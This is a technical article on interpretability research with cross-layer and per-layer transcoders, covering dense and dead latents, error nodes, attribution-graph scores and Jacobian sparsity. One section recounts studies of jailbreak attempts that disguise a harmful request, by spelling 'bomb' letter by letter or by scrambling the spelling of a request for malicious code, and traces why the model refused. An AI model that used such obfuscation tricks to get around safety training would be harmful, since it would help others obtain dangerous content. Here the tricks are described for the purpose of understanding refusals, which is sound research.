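There is weaker evidence of the same effect in GPT-2. A CLT had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained jointly on the same activations, had a similar number in every layer, so the uneven profile comes from the CLT's design. This doesn't prove that the CLT skipped steps, because GPT-2's true steps are unknown.

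### The ten densest latents

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson inspected the ten densest latents in a 30-million-latent CLT trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found plausible interpretations for six. Many of the ten concern tokenization or grammar, including latents for content words, newlines, commas and places where a sentence could end.

Chen and Batson were surprised to find any interpretable dense latents, since a dictionary this large has plenty of room to split them into rarer ones. They suspect that all ten have some interpretable role, but this goes well beyond their evidence, which is a plausible interpretation for each of six. They also consider that the other four might make sense only as parts of a shared subspace, as dense SAE latents sometimes do.

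Chen and Batson found none of the antipodal pairs that are common among dense SAE latents. To compare two latents, they joined each one's decoder vectors for all layers into a single vector and took the cosine. The early-layer latents for content words, newlines and commas had cosines of about 0.5 with one another. The two latents closest to opposite in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where a sentence or clause could end, had a cosine of only −0.14.

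They attribute this to the different problems the two kinds of dictionary solve. An SAE needs opposite decoder columns to reconstruct both signs of a variable, whereas a transcoder needs them only if the MLP produces opposite outputs for the two signs. In the absolute-value network, for example, the rules for $x_i$ and $-x_i$ have opposite encoder rows but identical decoder columns, with a cosine of +1. A search for signed variables in a transcoder should therefore compare encoder rows as well as decoder columns.

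The cosine of joined vectors can also understate opposition between latents in different layers. Suppose one latent writes equally to 16 layers, and another writes equally to only the last four of them, in exactly the opposite directions. Their cosine is −0.5, not −1. This doesn't affect latents in the same layer, and it's no reason to think many pairs were missed. But the result comes from one CLT, so it doesn't rule out antipodal pairs in ordinary transcoders.

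### When an explanation ends in error nodes

Researchers use CLTs to draw *attribution graphs*, which trace the model's output on one prompt back through the active latents to the input tokens. Because the CLT's predictions are imperfect, the graphs also include *error nodes*, each of which represents the difference between an MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction at one layer and token. Error nodes influence later latents but have no inputs of their own, so researchers can't trace the output back any further through them.

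Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, reported these averages for their largest CLTs:

| Model | Latents | Normalized error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

The L0 values count active latents across all layers. The research model has 17 MLPs, so its L0 of 88 is only about five active latents per layer and shouldn't be compared with the L0 of 60 in the invented log.

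Small errors in each layer can add up. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the research model's MLPs with the CLT's predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard cases, since the test excluded tokens that the model got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence.

An attribution graph avoids this accumulation by adding the errors back, but it still doesn't explain them. In the same *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey studied a failed attempt to get around a model's safety training, known as a jailbreak. The prompt spelled out "bomb" letter by letter and asked how to make one, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. In the graph, latents for "bomb" activated latents for harmful requests, while the word "make" had little influence.

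One of the "bomb" latents looked like a possible cause of the refusal. But it fired more strongly on an ordinary question about how to detect a bomb, which the model answered, so it couldn't be the only cause. When Chen and Lindsey set it aside and traced back from the early harmful-request latents, they found mostly error nodes.

The graph was still useful because it showed that "make" had little influence on the response. This suggested that the model would also refuse if "make" were replaced with "detect", and it did, even though that request is harmless. Chen and Lindsey had found that spelling out the word made the model more likely to refuse, but not why. They speculate that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks seen in training, but they did not find a latent for obscured text, which would have supported this explanation.

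An average error of 21.7% can't reveal such a case. The error can be much larger on the few tokens that matter, or later layers can amplify a small error. Large errors on important tokens are more likely when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues traced another refusal, in which the request for malicious code had scrambled spelling, and found that nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes.

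Two scores measure the problem for a particular graph. *Completeness* is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents or tokens rather than errors. The *replacement score* is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt. On one example prompt, a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million latents, had almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores.

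| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length probably explains most of the difference. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. If 80% of the input at each step of the CLT's paths comes from latents or tokens, $0.80^{2.3} \approx 60\%$ of the influence avoids error nodes. With 78% for the per-layer transcoders, the estimate is $0.78^{3.7} \approx 40\%$. The CLT's advantage therefore comes partly from its shorter paths, which can be wrong, as the Boolean example shows.

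Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Dead latents and their remedies

There is much less evidence on dead latents in transcoders than in SAEs. Latents should get stuck in the same way, but a remedy has to deal with separate input and output vectors, because a transcoder, unlike an SAE, doesn't reconstruct its own input.

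Revival losses carry over to transcoders most easily. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) trains TopK transcoders and counts a latent as dead after 10 million forward passes without firing. It adds an auxiliary loss that repeats the prediction task using only dead latents, with the 1/32 weight common for AuxK. This shows that revival losses are practical for transcoders. The paper compares loss terms by how well the method removes concepts, so the comparison isn't evidence about how many latents the loss revives.

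Starting latents in the active subspace is less likely to help transcoders, because MLP outputs are usually close to full rank already. The last two layers of Llama-3.1-8B may be an exception, since their MLP outputs had a lower effective rank than those of other layers, and SAEs trained on them had more dead latents. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* extended the method to Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers, by giving the encoder and decoder separate subspaces that match the inputs and outputs of each attention head, and the share of dead units fell sharply.

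Centering a transcoder would mean subtracting the mean of the MLP's input before encoding and starting the output bias at the mean of the MLP's output. The offset may be less of a problem for the transcoders that McDougall and colleagues trained on Gemma 3, because they read the input after RMSNorm, whose learned weights can shrink the large dimensions. Qiu and colleagues found this shrinking in other language models. Measuring outlier severity on the normalized input would show whether an offset remains.

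### Sparse connections in trained networks

A transcoder's L0 doesn't show how many earlier variables each active latent depends on. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* measures such dependence with two SAEs, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. Let $z_j^{\text{in}}$ and $z_i^{\text{out}}$ be their latents' activations. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z_i^{\text{out}}}{\partial z_j^{\text{in}}},$$

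which measure how much each output latent responds to a small change in each input latent. With 32 active latents on each side, at most 1,024 of these derivatives can be nonzero on a given token. Training adds a penalty on their absolute values, so that each output latent depends strongly on only a few input latents.

The derivatives were substantially sparser in trained Pythia models than in randomly re-initialized ones. The difference was fairly small for ordinary SAEs and much larger for SAEs trained with the penalty. Auto-interpretability scores had not distinguished trained networks from random ones, so the difference in sparsity is better evidence that the method finds something the network learned.

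Derivatives describe only small changes, but here they also predicted larger ones. Reducing an input latent's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5) changed the output latent by almost exactly the predicted amount in 97.7% of pairs.

The comparison with random networks counts derivatives above fixed cutoffs, so a random MLP could look less sparse just because all its derivatives are larger. A measure that ignores overall size, such as the share of derivatives needed to make up 90% of their total, would rule out this explanation. The method also covers one MLP at a time and uses pairs of SAEs, so it doesn't show that a transcoder's L0 or density would distinguish trained from random networks.

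Olah instead uses Jacobians to penalize differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the MLP's. In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the memorizing latent. Olah warns that an exact match may be undesirable in real networks, because superposition probably adds many small derivatives that aren't worth imitating.

### Which active latents affect the answer

A latent's density doesn't show whether its output matters. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), describe two CLT latents for "green" that had similar top examples and promoted similar words. Both were active when the researchers asked a model for the color of grass, but suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

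The latents' connections to later latents explained the difference. The first connected to latents for naming colors, including one for saying "green", and the second to latents for the hexadecimal codes that web pages use for colors. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

To test the idea more widely, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. The table gives the average rank of the correct latent, scaled so that 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5.

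| Information about each latent | Scaled rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The texts alone were barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped more than promoted words did, but the ranking was still far from reliable. The ten groups were chosen for their confusing descriptions, so they can't show how large the benefit is for typical latents. Still, the result suggests a better way to judge dense transcoder latents. If two latents fire equally often, a researcher can compare what they connect to, then suppress each one on prompts where those connections should matter.

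### SAE results that still need a transcoder test

Two SAE results do carry over to transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many latents in public transcoders vary between training runs, so labels for individual latents need to be checked with new seeds, as they do for SAEs. Larger CLTs also split latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Latents became less general as the CLT grew, so the number of latents doesn't measure how many rules the network has, either.

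For other results, the evidence described so far comes from SAEs. Each experiment would need some changes to work for transcoders.

| Result for SAEs | A transcoder version |
|---|---|
| Random networks can give auto-interpretability scores similar to trained ones | Train transcoders on the MLPs of a random network, and compare their FVU with that of a linear map |
| Dictionaries with frozen random parts keep much of the probing accuracy | Freeze the encoder and the decoder in separate runs, since they now belong to different spaces |
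| Centering prevents most dead latents | Center the input and the output separately, then together |
| Removing the dense subspace prevents dense latents | Remove it from the MLP's input, and train on the output that the MLP gives for the reduced input |

The last experiment needs a new target because the original output may depend on the part of the input that was removed. If the transcoder were still trained to predict that output, its FVU could rise simply because it lacked information the MLP had used.
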